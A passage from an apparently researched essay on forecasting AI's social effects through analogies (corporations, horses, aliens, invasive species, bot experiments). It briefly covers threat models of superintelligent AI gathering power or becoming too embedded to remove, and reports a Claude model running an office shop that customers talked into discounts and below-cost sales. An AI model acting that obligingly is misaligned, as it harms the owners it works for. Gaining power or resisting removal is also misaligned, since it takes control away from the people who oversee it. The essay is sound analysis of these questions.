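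AI systems could have all these features, since they need not age and their owners can copy them. In the darkest future Kuipers considers, people survive but live under another agent's arrangements, as chickens and dairy cows do. He does not think this is inevitable. American law lets directors consider employees and the community if they can justify it by the company's long-term value to shareholders, and many companies treat their communities well.

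Few corporations last long, which weakens the argument about compounding. A typical company on an American stock exchange disappears within about ten years, most often because another company buys it. But the buyer keeps the assets, so these short lifespans mostly limit what any single corporation can accumulate.

A more important difference is that corporations are made of people. As Kuipers notes, most of a corporation's knowledge is in the minds and skills of its members. They can strike, resign or talk to a journalist, and the corporation has to pay them. Kulveit and colleagues worry about institutions that no longer need people in this way, and on balance the comparison supports that worry. Wages rose a great deal as corporations spread, but corporations needed workers during that time. A company run mostly by AI would still have a corporation's long life and political influence, but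 it would not have that need for workers.

The history of corporations also gives some idea of how long a society takes to respond. John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870, Congress passed the first federal law against monopolies in 1890, and the Supreme Court ordered the company broken up in 1911. A similar delay for AI would last for most of the period these forecasts cover.

### Immigrants

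Some people expect AI systems to affect society as immigrants do, by competing for jobs and changing a country's character. Immigration is a promising comparison because economists have measured its effects, but the effects are uncertain even in a recent case that they have studied closely. In 1980 about 125,000 Cubans came to Florida by boat within a few months, and Miami's labour force grew by about 7%. The economist David Card compared Miami with four similar cities and found almost no effect on the wages or unemployment of less-skilled workers. In 2017 George Borjas re-examined the data and found that the wages of men who had not finished high school had fallen by 10% to 30%. Other economists objected that his figures came from very few men.

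Even if Card is right, the case offers limited reassurance about AI. Immigrants rent flats and buy food, so they create work as well as doing it. AI systems have no wages to spend, and their owners may spend the proceeds elsewhere. And a city that easily absorbed 7% more workers might not absorb software that did the work of seven times its labour force.

The comparison may be more accurate for politics. Immigration has become a leading issue in many countries, including some where most economists find only small effects on wages. Anger about AI could likewise grow even if AI causes no large measurable loss. However, immigrants and their children can become citizens and vote, which over time gives politicians a reason to court them. AI systems cannot vote, so politicians would not have this reason to avoid campaigning against them.

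### Horses and dogs

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief suggested that machines might displace workers as they had displaced horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew several-fold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 20 million. As railways spread across the country, they increased the need for short horse-drawn trips to and from stations. The number peaked at about 26 million in the 1910s and fell to about three million by 1960. Tractors and lorries worked as their drivers intended and did no direct harm to horses. Farmers stopped breeding them once engines did the work for less than the price of horse feed.

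The case of horses matches the supposition closely, and it shows again how misleading the early decades can be. A forecaster in 1890 had fifty years of evidence that steam power was good for horses. But horses owned nothing and could not vote. A person whose work is worth less than the cost of food might still live on a pension, shares in AI companies or payments from the state. The comparison is therefore more useful for forecasting wages than living standards, which also depend on who will own the AI and whether governments will still have to listen to voters.

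Other comparisons with animals are about what AI systems themselves will be like. People who expect trouble sometimes choose chimpanzees. A critic asked why golden retrievers would not do equally well, since breeders select dogs for good behaviour, much as developers select an AI system's behaviour in training, and hardly anyone does this with chimpanzees. The reply was that the retriever is also a hand-picked example, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species, and each took a long time. If we suppose that AI does not work against people, the retriever is the better comparison, but how society would change if everyone had such an AI remains an open question.

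### Visitors from space

People also compare powerful AI to the arrival of an alien civilisation. Nobody has ever met one, so any forecast based on this comparison has to rely on evidence from human history or on theory.

*Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) is the most careful treatment. They found that earlier writers tended to pick one outcome that reflected their own hopes or fears. To avoid this, they collected many scenarios, sorted them by whether contact would be beneficial, neutral or harmful to humanity, and divided the harmful ones into intentional and unintentional harm. They list relatively many harmful scenarios but warn that this does not make harm likely, and they estimate no probabilities.

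Baum and colleagues reason that any alien civilisation able to contact us is probably much older and more capable, because people have had radio for only about a century. The outcome would then depend mostly on what it wants, especially whether it values everyone's interests or only its own. If AI became that much more capable than people, its goals would matter just as much. But developers train AI systems on human writing and can test them before release, which nobody can do with aliens. Baum and colleagues also note that a civilisation may contain members with very different aims. That seems even more likely for AI, which rival companies build and millions of customers direct.

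Their categories make a useful checklist for non-adversarial AI. Assuming that AI does not work against people rules out harm that a system intends towards its own users, but benefit, indifference and accidental harm are still possible.

### Do encounters usually end badly?

The January collection gives precedents for thirteen ways in which superintelligent AI could go wrong. The first is that an agent with a decisive advantage can make choices that nobody else can contest, with examples ranging from the Normans to Bismarck. The second is that agents with almost any goal tend to gather power, with examples including revolutionary governments, religious orders and tumours. The collection achieves the author's aim of showing that worries about AI resemble things that have happened. However, it cannot be used to estimate how often they happen, because the author chose every precedent for the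 harm it did.

A few of the precedents do not require hostility. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 90% of the staff threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The author sees this as a small preview of an AI system too embedded to remove. Software may not have supporters to act on its behalf, as Altman did, but a hospital that could not run its wards without a scheduling system would have a strong reason to keep it, even if the system never resisted removal.

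A contrary argument, also drawn from nature and history, is that powerful agents with different goals mostly settle into one of three arrangements. In mutualism both sides benefit, as when people look after bees because bees pollinate crops. In avoidance, keeping apart is easier than fighting, so divers swim away from jellyfish and nobody tries to exterminate them. In indifference, the stronger side hardly notices the weaker, as with people and plankton. The argument is meant to cover even AI that does not share human goals. Greater ability would make it easier for such AI to destroy people, but also easier to cooperate with them or avoid them, so on this view there is no reason to expect catastrophe more often than in past encounters.

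This is a reasonable objection to the assumption that a stronger agent must be destructive, but the count behind it is misleading. Suppose people share a region with 10,000 species, compete for land with 100 of them, and have nothing to do with the rest. If 40 of the competitors die out, that is only 0.4% of all the species but 40% of the competitors. AI systems that do people's jobs and advise their governments will not be as remote from people as people are from plankton. The author accepts that indifference can be deadly, and mentions the plants and animals of the rainforest as an example.

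We also learn little about how the weaker side lives from knowing which of the three arrangements applies. Each winter, beekeepers drive most of America's commercial hives to California by lorry so the bees can pollinate almond trees. This counts as mutualism, but people decide where the bees live and when they move. Someone who fears gradual disempowerment could agree that people and AI will settle into mutualism and still object to it.

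### Structured analogies

Most people who forecast by analogy consider only one case. American officials who approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, relied on Milford Haven in Britain, which they considered the most comparable site. Two researchers pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later, a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil.

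Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tell this story and propose a method that makes people look for more analogies. An administrator describes the new situation neutrally, lists its possible outcomes and recruits experts, preferably at least five. Each expert names as many similar past cases as possible, notes their similarities to and differences from the new situation, and rates their overall similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also matches each case to one of the listed outcomes. The administrator then derives the forecast from these answers using a fixed rule, such as choosing the outcome of the highest-rated case.

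Green and Armstrong tested this on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over water from a dam. They disguised the details so that experts would not recognise the conflicts. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes, and random guesses would have been right 28% of the time. Experts using unaided judgment were right 32% of the time, and those using structured analogies 46%. The figure rose to 60% for experts who thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one. Discussing the problem with others did not help. The journal version, Green and Armstrong (2007), gives the same main results. Green, in *The Ombudsman*, also found that experts' unaided forecasts were little better than those of novices.

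The improvement from 32% to 46% is encouraging, although the method was still wrong more often than right. A good part of the improvement came from the water dispute, where structured analogies were right 92% of the time and unaided judgment 50%. Without that conflict, the averages are about 39% for structured analogies and 29% for unaided judgment. In the nurses' dispute, unaided judgment did better, by 73% to 57%. Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to methods at random. The analogies questionnaire took more work, so the people who completed it may have been more careful or better informed. But Green and Armstrong counted experts who could not think of any analogy as unaided, and these experts did slightly better than the rest of that group, which raised its average.

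It is less clear that the method would work for the long-run effects of AI. Nurses have gone on strike many times, and an expert may have sat in on the negotiations, but nobody alive has direct experience of the conquest of Mexico or the early growth of corporations. Alghassab, Nikolopoulos and colleagues (2019) applied the method to long-term forecasts in *Long-Term Economic Forecasting with Structured Analogies and Interaction Groups*, but they did not aim to measure its accuracy.

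Past cases help most when many of them closely resemble the one being forecast. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a small team on a new school curriculum in Israel, and the members guessed that their proposal would take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member about similar projects. He recalled that about 40% of the teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought this team was probably below average. The project took eight years. He had known about the earlier teams from the start but had not used that knowledge in his own guess.

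### An illustration with four cases

Suppose a ministry asks whether most office workers will be better off, about as well off or worse off twenty years after AI systems take over much of their work. The table applies Green and Armstrong's method to four of the cases above. The ratings are invented for illustration, and another person would choose different ones.

| Past case | Similarity (0–10) | Outcome for those already there |
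|---|---|---|
| Engines replace horses in the United States | 7 | Worse off |
| Corporations spread in the United States | 6 | Better off |
| Cubans arrive in Miami in 1980 | 5 | About as well off |
| Spain conquers Mexico | 2 | Worse off |

The replacement of horses is the highest-rated case, so the ministry forecasts that office workers will be worse off. But one member might persuade the others to drop that case because horses could neither own shares nor vote. Corporations would then have the highest rating, and the ministry would forecast that office workers will be better off, although nobody had learned anything new about AI.

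Adding up each outcome's ratings across all the cases is only a little steadier. "Worse off" gets 9 of the 20 points, or 45%, "better off" gets 30% and "about as well off" gets 25%. Removing the horses leaves 13 points, and "worse off" falls to 15%, while "better off" rises to 46% and "about as well off" to 38%. These shares are not probabilities, because the ratings are not based on how often anything happens.

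The entries in the last column are open to dispute too. Borjas argues that the least educated workers in Miami were worse off. American workers were better off by 1910 than in 1870, but railways, schools and new farmland may have contributed more to this than corporations did. In this method, experts judge how similar a case is and how it ended, but not whether the similar features caused the ending.

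The exercise can still be useful, because it shows the ministry what it disagrees about. The comparison with horses depends on how cheaply a machine can do the work, and the objection to it depends on what people own and whether they can vote. The ministry can study these questions directly.

### Metaphors and policy

A poor analogy can affect the future even if it is useless for forecasting. In 2023, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. He sorted them by whether they describe what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an evolutionary process, autocomplete), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal, a slave), what people use it for (a companion, a weapon) or what its side effects are (a pollutant, a driver of changing values).

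Maas traces how such comparisons influence research, investment, laws and court cases. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigns against American ideas condemned cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Soviet scientists came to see computers as tools to think with rather than as thinking machines, and their Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. In American courts, artists suing the makers of image generators have called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Others said the programs were more like an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. A court that accepted this second comparison would be less likely to find copyright infringement.

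The influence of analogies has limits. In a 2011 experiment that Maas describes, people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher policing than people who read about it as a "virus", but most people in both groups preferred tougher policing.

Maas does not want policymakers to give up analogies. He thinks an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a given purpose. That may be true of a metaphor in a speech, but a forecast based on an analogy can be wrong. A forecast for 2056 also should not depend on which metaphors are popular, because these change quickly. A blogger who listed metaphors for AI in August 2024 found mostly images of wonder and usefulness, such as oracles and assistants. Making Science Public (2025) reports that the range of metaphors had shifted by late 2025.

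### History at a workshop

Planners can use history to imagine more possible outcomes, rather than to predict one. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop that the research organisation RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington in June 2024. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress. They practised backcasting, which means picking a desirable future and working out how society could have got there.

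One group received a scenario for 2045 in which people govern themselves through an AI tool that gathers everyone's opinions, and the world economy has grown twentyfold, which would require growth of about 15% a year. In the other group's scenario, people with AI implants live in harmony with people without them. After a morning's work, the participants heard about three episodes from economic history: investment booms and crashes, the monopolies of the late nineteenth century, and machines that replaced workers. They then revised their accounts.

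In the morning, the groups mostly criticised the scenarios and sketched familiar paths. In the afternoon, they talked more broadly about whether twentieth-century institutions would still work and how regulators could keep up. Many expected AI to concentrate economic power, as the old monopolies did.

Lempert and colleagues think the history helped, but they did not formally evaluate its effect. People may think more broadly the second time they discuss a problem. The participants had also received 30 pages on the historical episodes before they came, so the history could have influenced the morning discussion too. The expectation of concentrated power is also weak evidence, because the organisers had chosen monopolies as one of the three episodes. Lempert and colleagues suggest a better test that would include historical cases in some workshops but not others.

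### Could forecasters do without analogies?

One critic argued in 2024 that people who discuss AI risk should largely stop relying on analogies and argue from evidence about AI itself. His main complaint was that they use analogies selectively. They choose analogies to chimpanzees or aliens because these create the impression they want, but readily point out the flaws when somebody compares AI to a toaster. He said listeners come away believing they have a model of how AI will behave.

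The critic then described the future he expected, with AI systems born into human society, shaped by people and befriending hundreds of millions of them. A reader replied that this was also an analogy, because it makes AI systems sound like children, who usually turn out well when they grow up among people. The critic answered that he had labelled the passage as a picture and not an argument. That is a fair defence, but the exchange shows how hard it is to describe something that does not exist yet without comparing it to something that does. Models can depend on analogies too. Granovetter's thresholds came from thinking about riots, and anyone who applies them to accounting firms is assuming that firms resemble rioters in the relevant way.

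The way people recall comparisons makes the problem worse. Psychologists have found that people judge a comparison mainly by whether the two things work alike, but that superficial resemblance has more influence on which cases come to mind. Chatbots talk, so people easily think of other things that talk. They are less likely to think of a limited company or a draught horse, though either may be a better comparison for some purposes.

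The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The critic accepts analogies for explaining an idea, and also as evidence if someone looks for all the relevant cases, without favouring those that suit the argument, and works out a base rate. None of the comparisons with people, companies or animals has come close to meeting that standard so far. Nobody has a complete list of encounters between societies, and historians would not agree on what belongs on it. Ecologists have come closer to a complete list of the species that people have carried to new places, from cane toads to garden plants.

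## Introduced species as evidence

People have moved so many species around the world that ecologists can estimate base rates, which historians of conquest cannot. An introduced species is one that people have brought to a region where it did not live before. It counts as invasive if it passes through four stages: it arrives, establishes itself by breeding in the wild without help, spreads, and damages something people value.

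### How many species get through

Ecologists long relied on a rule of thumb called the tens rule, which goes back to work by Mark Williamson in the 1980s and 1990s. Jeschke (2011) explains in *What we know and don't know about invasive vertebrates in Europe* that, under this rule, about ten of every 100 species people introduce should establish themselves, and one of those ten should spread widely. In another version, about 10% of established species, or 1% of all introduced ones, are expected to cause serious damage.

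The tens rule seems to be wrong. Jeschke and Pyšek (2018), in *Tens rule*, pooled 102 tests of it from 65 publications and found no support. On average, about 25% of plants and invertebrates got through each step, as did about 50% of vertebrates. The rule's error grows over two steps. At these rates, about 25 of 100 introduced plants would establish themselves and six would spread (0.25² ≈ 0.06), while about 25 of 100 introduced vertebrates would spread. The rule predicts that one in 100 would spread.

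The newer figures also have a weakness. *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* points out that ecologists usually know nothing about the introductions that failed. If the records show 100 introductions and 25 successes, but another 150 species died out unnoticed, the true success rate is 10%, not 25%. The tens rule may therefore be less wrong for accidental arrivals than the pooled tests suggest.

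A forecaster who knows something about the species can improve on the average. *Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds* presents a model of foreign birds in Taiwan in which the 39 species that had already invaded at least two countries had a 59% chance of establishing themselves, compared with 23% for the other 56. According to *Invaders on the Wing*, ecologists widely agree that the number of animals released also matters. One bad winter can wipe out a small group, or its members may fail to find mates.

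### Why harm is harder to predict

To establish itself, a species mostly needs a suitable climate, food and enough others of its kind, and its history elsewhere is a fair guide to whether it can. The harm it does depends much more on what already lives in the new place. *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* (Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues, 2012) compares the evidence for six leading hypotheses. The three with the best support all concern how a newcomer interacts with its surroundings, which nobody can learn by studying the species on its own. The newcomer may have left its natural enemies behind, it may have a weapon, such as a poison, that local species have never met, or earlier introduced species may make life easier for it.

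Harm is also hard to measure. A farmer can put a price on a lost crop, but *The impacts of biological invasions* describes other losses, such as the disappearance of native species, as difficult or impossible to express in money. People may even disagree about whether a species' effects are good or bad. *In the belly of the beast* reports that some spreading species have had neutral or beneficial effects in certain settings, so two ecologists could agree on what a species has done and still disagree about whether to call it invasive.

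### Time lags

Many introduced species go unnoticed for decades before they spread. *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants* cites an estimate that trees introduced to Europe took 170 years on average to begin spreading, and shrubs 131 years. These figures are rough because they come from old planting lists and catalogues of wild plants, which were sometimes published decades apart. *Darwin's naturalization hypothesis does not explain the spread of nonnative weed species* gives lags of 24 to 54 years for herbs and grasses, 30 to 50 for tropical trees and 80 to 350 for trees elsewhere.

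Estimates of the lag depend on the method, even in one place. In Hawaii, *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders* estimates a delay of about 80 years between a cultivated plant's arrival and its growing wild, while experimental plantings there suggest short lags. All such averages also leave out species that have not spread yet, some of which will turn out to have had the longest lags.

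Ordinary exponential growth explains part of the delay. *Population growth lags in introduced species* distinguishes its slow-looking start from prolonged lags, in which a population stays small for a long time. Suppose ten plants escape from a garden and their number doubles every five years. After 50 years there are about 10,000, and a botanist might be the first to notice them. After another 50 there would be about ten million if nothing stopped them. The plant would seem to have suddenly taken off, although its growth rate never changed.

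Before a species arrives, officials sometimes have to forecast how long it will take to start spreading. *Pest risk assessment of Leucinodes orbonalis for the European Union* does this for a moth whose caterpillars eat aubergines. Its central estimate is 34.5 years from the first breeding population to steady spread, with a 90% range of 4.8 to 92.2 years. The range is this wide even though the assessors could study a closely related moth that has been spreading in Spain since the 1950s.

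### The cane toad and the cactus moth

In the early 1930s, sugar growers in Queensland were losing crops to cane beetles, whose larvae eat the roots. Officials knew of a South American toad that would eat these beetles if it could reach them. In 1935 they imported about a hundred toads, bred them and released the young in the cane fields. But the adult beetles lived at the top of the cane, and the toads were poor jumpers and even worse climbers, so the growers still had beetles decades later. Sourbut, who writes mainly about AI and computer science, tells this story in an essay about a trip to Australia.

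People also introduced toads to Australia, where they ate almost anything, bred fast and poisoned most predators that tried to eat them. The toads spread through Queensland and into New South Wales and the Northern Territory, and populations of goannas (large monitor lizards) fell steeply. Some birds have learned to eat around the poison glands. Repeated attempts to push the toads back have failed. Researchers are now considering toad viruses, as well as genes that nearly all of a toad's offspring would inherit and that would, for example, make them all male. Sourbut thinks the genes would be safer than a virus, because a virus can spread to other animals, while toads do not breed with other species.

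*Improving the Reliability of Judgements* disputes the cane toad's reputation as a failure of expert foresight. The entomologist Walter Froggatt clearly predicted the harm in 1936, soon after the first releases, when the toads still occupied only a small part of Queensland, but political and public pressure overrode his advice. One correct warning is weak evidence that such harm is predictable in general, because we would also need to know how many similar warnings about other species proved wrong.

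The moth *Cactoblastis cactorum* did what people wanted when they introduced it to Australia. By the 1920s, prickly pear, a cactus that settlers had brought from the Americas, had overrun about 24 million hectares in the east of the country. Scientists imported the moth from Argentina and began releasing it in 1926. Its caterpillars tunnel through the cactus pads, and within about seven years they had destroyed most of the prickly pear. Australia has no native cacti, so the moth had little else to eat, and it still controls prickly pear there.

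This success encouraged people to use the moth elsewhere. In 1957 they introduced it to the Caribbean island of Nevis, where farmers regarded some of the native cacti as weeds. It reached Florida from the Caribbean by 1989, probably carried by accident, though it may have spread on its own. In *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* (2014), Suckling and Sforza rated its damage to one rare Florida cactus as massive, the top of their five-step scale. They thought it was likely to attack about 87 cactus species native to North America, though it was too early to say how badly it would damage most of them. The moth had not changed since 1926, but its thirty years of good results in Australia were a reliable guide only for countries without native cacti, and a very poor one for North America.

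### How often biological control goes wrong

Biological control is the use of one species to suppress another. Toads and cactus moths are its most famous cases, which makes them a bad sample. Suckling and Sforza tried to cover every organism that people had deliberately released against weeds up to May 2012. They counted 512, most of them insects, and found no record of harm to other plants for 91.6%. Another 39 fed on other plants without reducing their populations. Only four, or 0.8%, caused populations of other plants to decline, and all the plants that declined were cacti or thistles closely related to the target weed.

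Some harm may have gone unrecorded, although Suckling and Sforza argue that somebody would probably have noticed a shrinking plant population. Their count also covers only direct damage to plants and leaves out the cane toad, which people released to control an insect and eats a wide range of prey. Most weed-control insects feed on a few related plants, so their low rate of harm is weak evidence about releases of animals with broader diets.

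Testing has improved since scientists released the thistle seed weevil in the United States in 1969. They had checked that it would not damage crops, and it did not, but it attacked native thistles, which ranchers at the time considered worthless. Scientists now also test whether an insect will feed on native relatives of the target weed, and Suckling and Sforza think that regulators would no longer allow either the weevil or the cactus moth. The serious damage they found came from releases between the 1950s and 1988. This is encouraging, though recent releases have also had less time to do visible damage.

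The 1969 tests were accurate but too narrow. Stricter tests can lead to the opposite error, in which regulators reject a safe insect and leave farmers with the weed, because an insect in a cage may eat a plant it would ignore in a field. This mistake is harder to discover, since nobody finds out what a rejected insect would have done.

### Screening plants at the border

Importers usually bring in plants because somebody wants them. *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways* (Lonsdale, 2010) reports that 67% of the foreign plants now growing wild in Australia were introduced for gardens or farming. Since 1997, Australia has assessed new plants before letting them in (Weber, Panetta and colleagues, 2009, *An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation*). According to the Department of Agriculture's *Weed Risk Assessment system*, an assessor answers up to 49 questions about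 a plant's history, biology and undesirable traits, and most answers add or subtract a point. The government admits plants that score below 1, refuses those that score above 6, and holds the rest for further study.

The Australian weed risk assessment system does well in tests. In *Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies*, Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues (2008) averaged results from places as different as Florida, Hawaii and the Czech Republic. The system correctly identified 90% of major invaders and 70% of plants that had not become invasive. Yet some ecologists regard predicting invasions as hopeless. Lonsdale argues that both sides can be right, because even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms when what is being tested for is rare.

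Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed species are harmful, and a test is right 85% of the time on both harmful and harmless species. It flags 17 of the 20 harmful species and 15% of the 980 harmless ones, or 147. Of the 164 flagged species, only 17, or about 10%, are harmful. In general, if a share p of species is harmful and the test is right with probability a on both kinds, the harmful share among flagged species is pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)).

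The developers of the Australian system calibrated it on 370 species, of which 286 were weeds. With that mixture, 95% of the species flagged by the same 85% accurate test would be weeds. Lonsdale gives other reasons to distrust high scores. Assessors often already know which plants are weeds, and a plant that counts as harmless today may only be in a long lag before it spreads.

Even so, screening can be worthwhile when most of its alarms are false. If a government refuses all 164 flagged plants, it avoids 17 harmful species and gives up 147 harmless ones. Refusal is worthwhile if the average harmful species does more than about 8.6 times (147/17) as much harm as the average harmless one does good. Many weeds probably exceed that ratio easily, since one more garden shrub is worth little and a bad weed can burden farmers for a century. The ratio needed depends heavily on the base rate, and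 published estimates of the share of introduced plants that become weeds range from 0.01% to 17%. The table repeats the calculation for three base rates.

| Harmful species per 1,000 | Flagged | Harmful share of those flagged | Cost of a harmful species, relative to the benefit of a harmless one, at which refusal pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 151 | 1% | 88 times |
| 20 | 164 | 10% | 8.6 times |
| 170 | 269 | 54% | 0.9 times |

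Researchers who have considered the costs disagree about whether such systems are worthwhile. *Weed risk assessment* (2012) concludes that they are usually not accurate enough, even allowing for costs and benefits, and may do no better than asking whether a plant has invaded elsewhere and whether the climate suits it. It recommends planning for several possible futures, watching for early signs of spread and acting quickly. *Agricultural Weed Assessment Calculator* cites an economic analysis that estimates Australia's system paid for itself within a decade and will save up to 1.8 billion Australian dollars over 50 years. That estimate depends on assumptions about what the plants refused entry would have done, which nobody observed. But it needs only a rough idea of the average refused plant, so it could be about right even if the system is often wrong about individual species.

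### What carries over to AI

The cane toad fits the assumption of non-adversarial AI better than Cortés does, because toads were not trying to take anything from anyone. Sourbut makes a similar point about Australia's extinct animals. Human activities caused the extinctions, more often than not through an introduced species. Most of the animals were not hunted to extinction, and hardly any of this was deliberate.

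His main lesson is about copying. Most species have long been in rough balance with their neighbours, so people rarely see how powerful reproduction is until a newcomer upsets that balance. He warns against letting AI copy itself even semi-autonomously without very careful thought, since "it only has to happen once". An obedient system would copy itself only when told to, which removes part of the danger. But people have good reasons to make copies, and competition may push them to make more than they would like.

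Sheep may be a closer comparison than toads because they stayed under their owners' control. Their numbers grew because wool was profitable, reaching about 100 million in Australia by the early 1890s. Even under that control, they ate the yam daisy, whose roots had been a staple food for Aboriginal people in the south-east.

Introduced species and AI models are both hard to take back, though for different reasons. Australians cannot find every toad. A company can switch off an AI model that runs on its own computers in an afternoon, but it cannot get back the copies of a model it has published for anyone to download. Even a model that the company could switch off may be hard to give up, like the hospital's scheduling system.

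The two cases are also similar in their lack of earlier exposure. Goannas evolved without toads and had no defence against their poison. The town hall that hired staff to handle forty letters of objection was similarly unprepared for AI. But people can read about another country's problem and prepare for it, while a goanna can't learn about toads before it meets one.

The comparison fails on design and control. Developers train AI systems for particular work and can change what they do. If a model gives bad medical advice, its developer can correct the error within days in every copy it runs. Nobody designed the toad for Australian cane fields, and the sugar growers had no way to change its behavior. An AI system also has an owner, whom a government can tax, fine or order to stop.

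Sourbut also considers whether the source of a problem could supply its remedy, as when one introduced species, a moth, cleared another, the prickly pear. He thinks this has usually failed with living things and that nothing guarantees it will work elsewhere. Biological control has a better record than he suggests, at least against weeds, but it depended on finding insects that ate almost nothing except the target. Anyone who hopes to keep AI in check with more AI, as Barak does, needs evidence from AI systems, because the moth's success doesn't show whether that would work.

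The analogy is attractive mainly for its base rates, but they are the part that transfers worst to AI. To apply one, a forecaster has to decide what counts as an introduction. If every AI product is a separate species, there are thousands of introductions, and the forecaster can expect some to do serious harm, which hardly anyone doubts. If AI as a whole is one species, the rate could be anything from 1% to 25%, depending on which rule the forecaster trusts and whether AI is more like a plant or a vertebrate, a question with no sensible answer.

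Ecologists are also best at predicting whether a species will establish itself, a stage AI has already passed. AI has hundreds of millions of users, and a quarter of American employers use it. Its harms remain uncertain. A species' record elsewhere is less useful for predicting harm, and the effects may take decades to appear. AI is also reaching most countries at about the same time, so few places have a longer history of it to learn from. The cactus moth is a reason for caution in applying their experience elsewhere. An AI system that improved public services in a country with strong courts might have quite different effects in a country without them.

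Screening may work better for AI than for plants, because people can try an AI system on a small scale and then withdraw it. Regulators who are unsure about a plant can hold it back for more study, but if they release it in one valley for a year, they cannot be certain of removing every seed. A town council can give a software agent a limited job for a month, watch what it does and end the trial. Researchers have already run experiments of roughly this kind.

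## What happened when software agents were placed among people

In the most controlled of these experiments, people play an online game in which some of the other players are programs. Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis published one of the best known in *Nature* in 2017. They recruited 4,000 people for 230 sessions, each with a network of 20 players. Every player chose one of three colours and could see only the colours chosen by their neighbours, the players they were linked to. The group succeeded if, within five minutes, no two neighbours had the same colour.

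Groups easily get stuck in this game because players drift towards the colour that clashes with the fewest neighbours, which leaves a few clashes that nobody can remove alone. In most sessions, Shirado and Christakis gave three of the 20 places to bots, programs that act on their own. The bots also looked for the colour with the fewest clashes, but some chose at random 10% or 30% of the time. Bots that were random 10% of the time and sat in the best-connected places cut the median time to a solution from about 232 seconds to about 103. Their random choices made neighbours reconsider colours they had settled on, which helped even players who had no link to a bot. Bots that chose at random 30% of the time, or never, gave no reliable improvement.

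The direction of this effect was predictable, because computer scientists have long added randomness to search programs to get them unstuck. The right amount of randomness is harder to predict. In *Random Choices can Facilitate the Solving of Collective Network Coloring Problems*, Jones (2021) simulated a two-colour version of the problem and found that the benefit depends on how many agents act randomly and at which step of their decision.

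Shirado and Christakis (2020) tested bots on a different problem in a later experiment, *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*. The 1,024 players, in 64 networks, could cooperate for the benefit of others or keep what they had. Cooperation usually declines in such games, but when bots intervened in people's choice of partners, it rose from 60.4% of decisions to 79.4%.

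Bots modelled on people have done worse. In *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game* (2021), 15 people played in a network with 15 programs that imitated earlier human players, and learned this only at the end. According to the review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), such mixed groups did worse than groups of only people or only bots. One possible reason is that the programmers had fitted the bots to games between people, and the game changed once half the players were bots. This would be an example of the Lucas critique. Someone who knew only that bots would join a group could not have predicted whether the group would do better or worse.

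### Language models in a team and in a shop

The bots in those games followed a few lines of rules. Harang Ju and Sinan Aral tested agents built on language models in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025). They randomly assigned 2,310 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent that could chat, write text and edit images. In the version posted in March 2025, people with an AI partner were about 60% more productive per worker and wrote better text, while pairs of people made better images. Ju and Aral then ran the advertisements on social media, where they received roughly five million views, and the two kinds did about equally well.

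This is a large effect from a proper random assignment, but it was measured on people who make advertisements. If every agency produced 60% more advertisements, readers' attention would not grow to match, so each advertisement would probably earn less.

An experiment in running a business went less well. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic let one of its Claude models manage a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers by chat. Customers talked it into discounts. It offered Anthropic's employees 25% off, although nearly all its customers were employees, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. The shop lost money because the model was too obliging, a failure one would expect from non-adversarial AI rather than adversarial AI. A single shop with no comparison group is weak evidence about shops in general,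 though, and a later version with better tools mostly stopped losing money.

### Wikipedia's maintenance bots

Trials like these last minutes or weeks, but Wikipedia has had bots for over twenty years, and its software records every edit. The bots remove vandalism, fix links and check spelling. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) examined 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 and counted reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change. Over those ten years, the average bot on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other humans three times. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's work for years.

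Tsvetkova and colleagues wrote that it was natural to expect bots to interact predictably and uneventfully. Taha Yasseri, a co-author, told the Oxford Internet Institute that the bots' antagonism came "as a surprise", since they all followed the same rules towards the same goal. The study therefore became a popular example of how benevolent software can go wrong in large enough numbers.

The comparison of 105 with three is misleading, partly because, as the paper explains, bots edit far more than people do and a smaller share of their edits are reverts. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) shows a bigger problem with treating a revert as a fight. For example, in 2009 a human editor put spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot updated the old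 links to it. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces, and a second bot updated the links again. In the data, this counts as the second bot undoing the first bot's work, but both bots used the same code and were updating links after changes by people who disagreed about the spacing.

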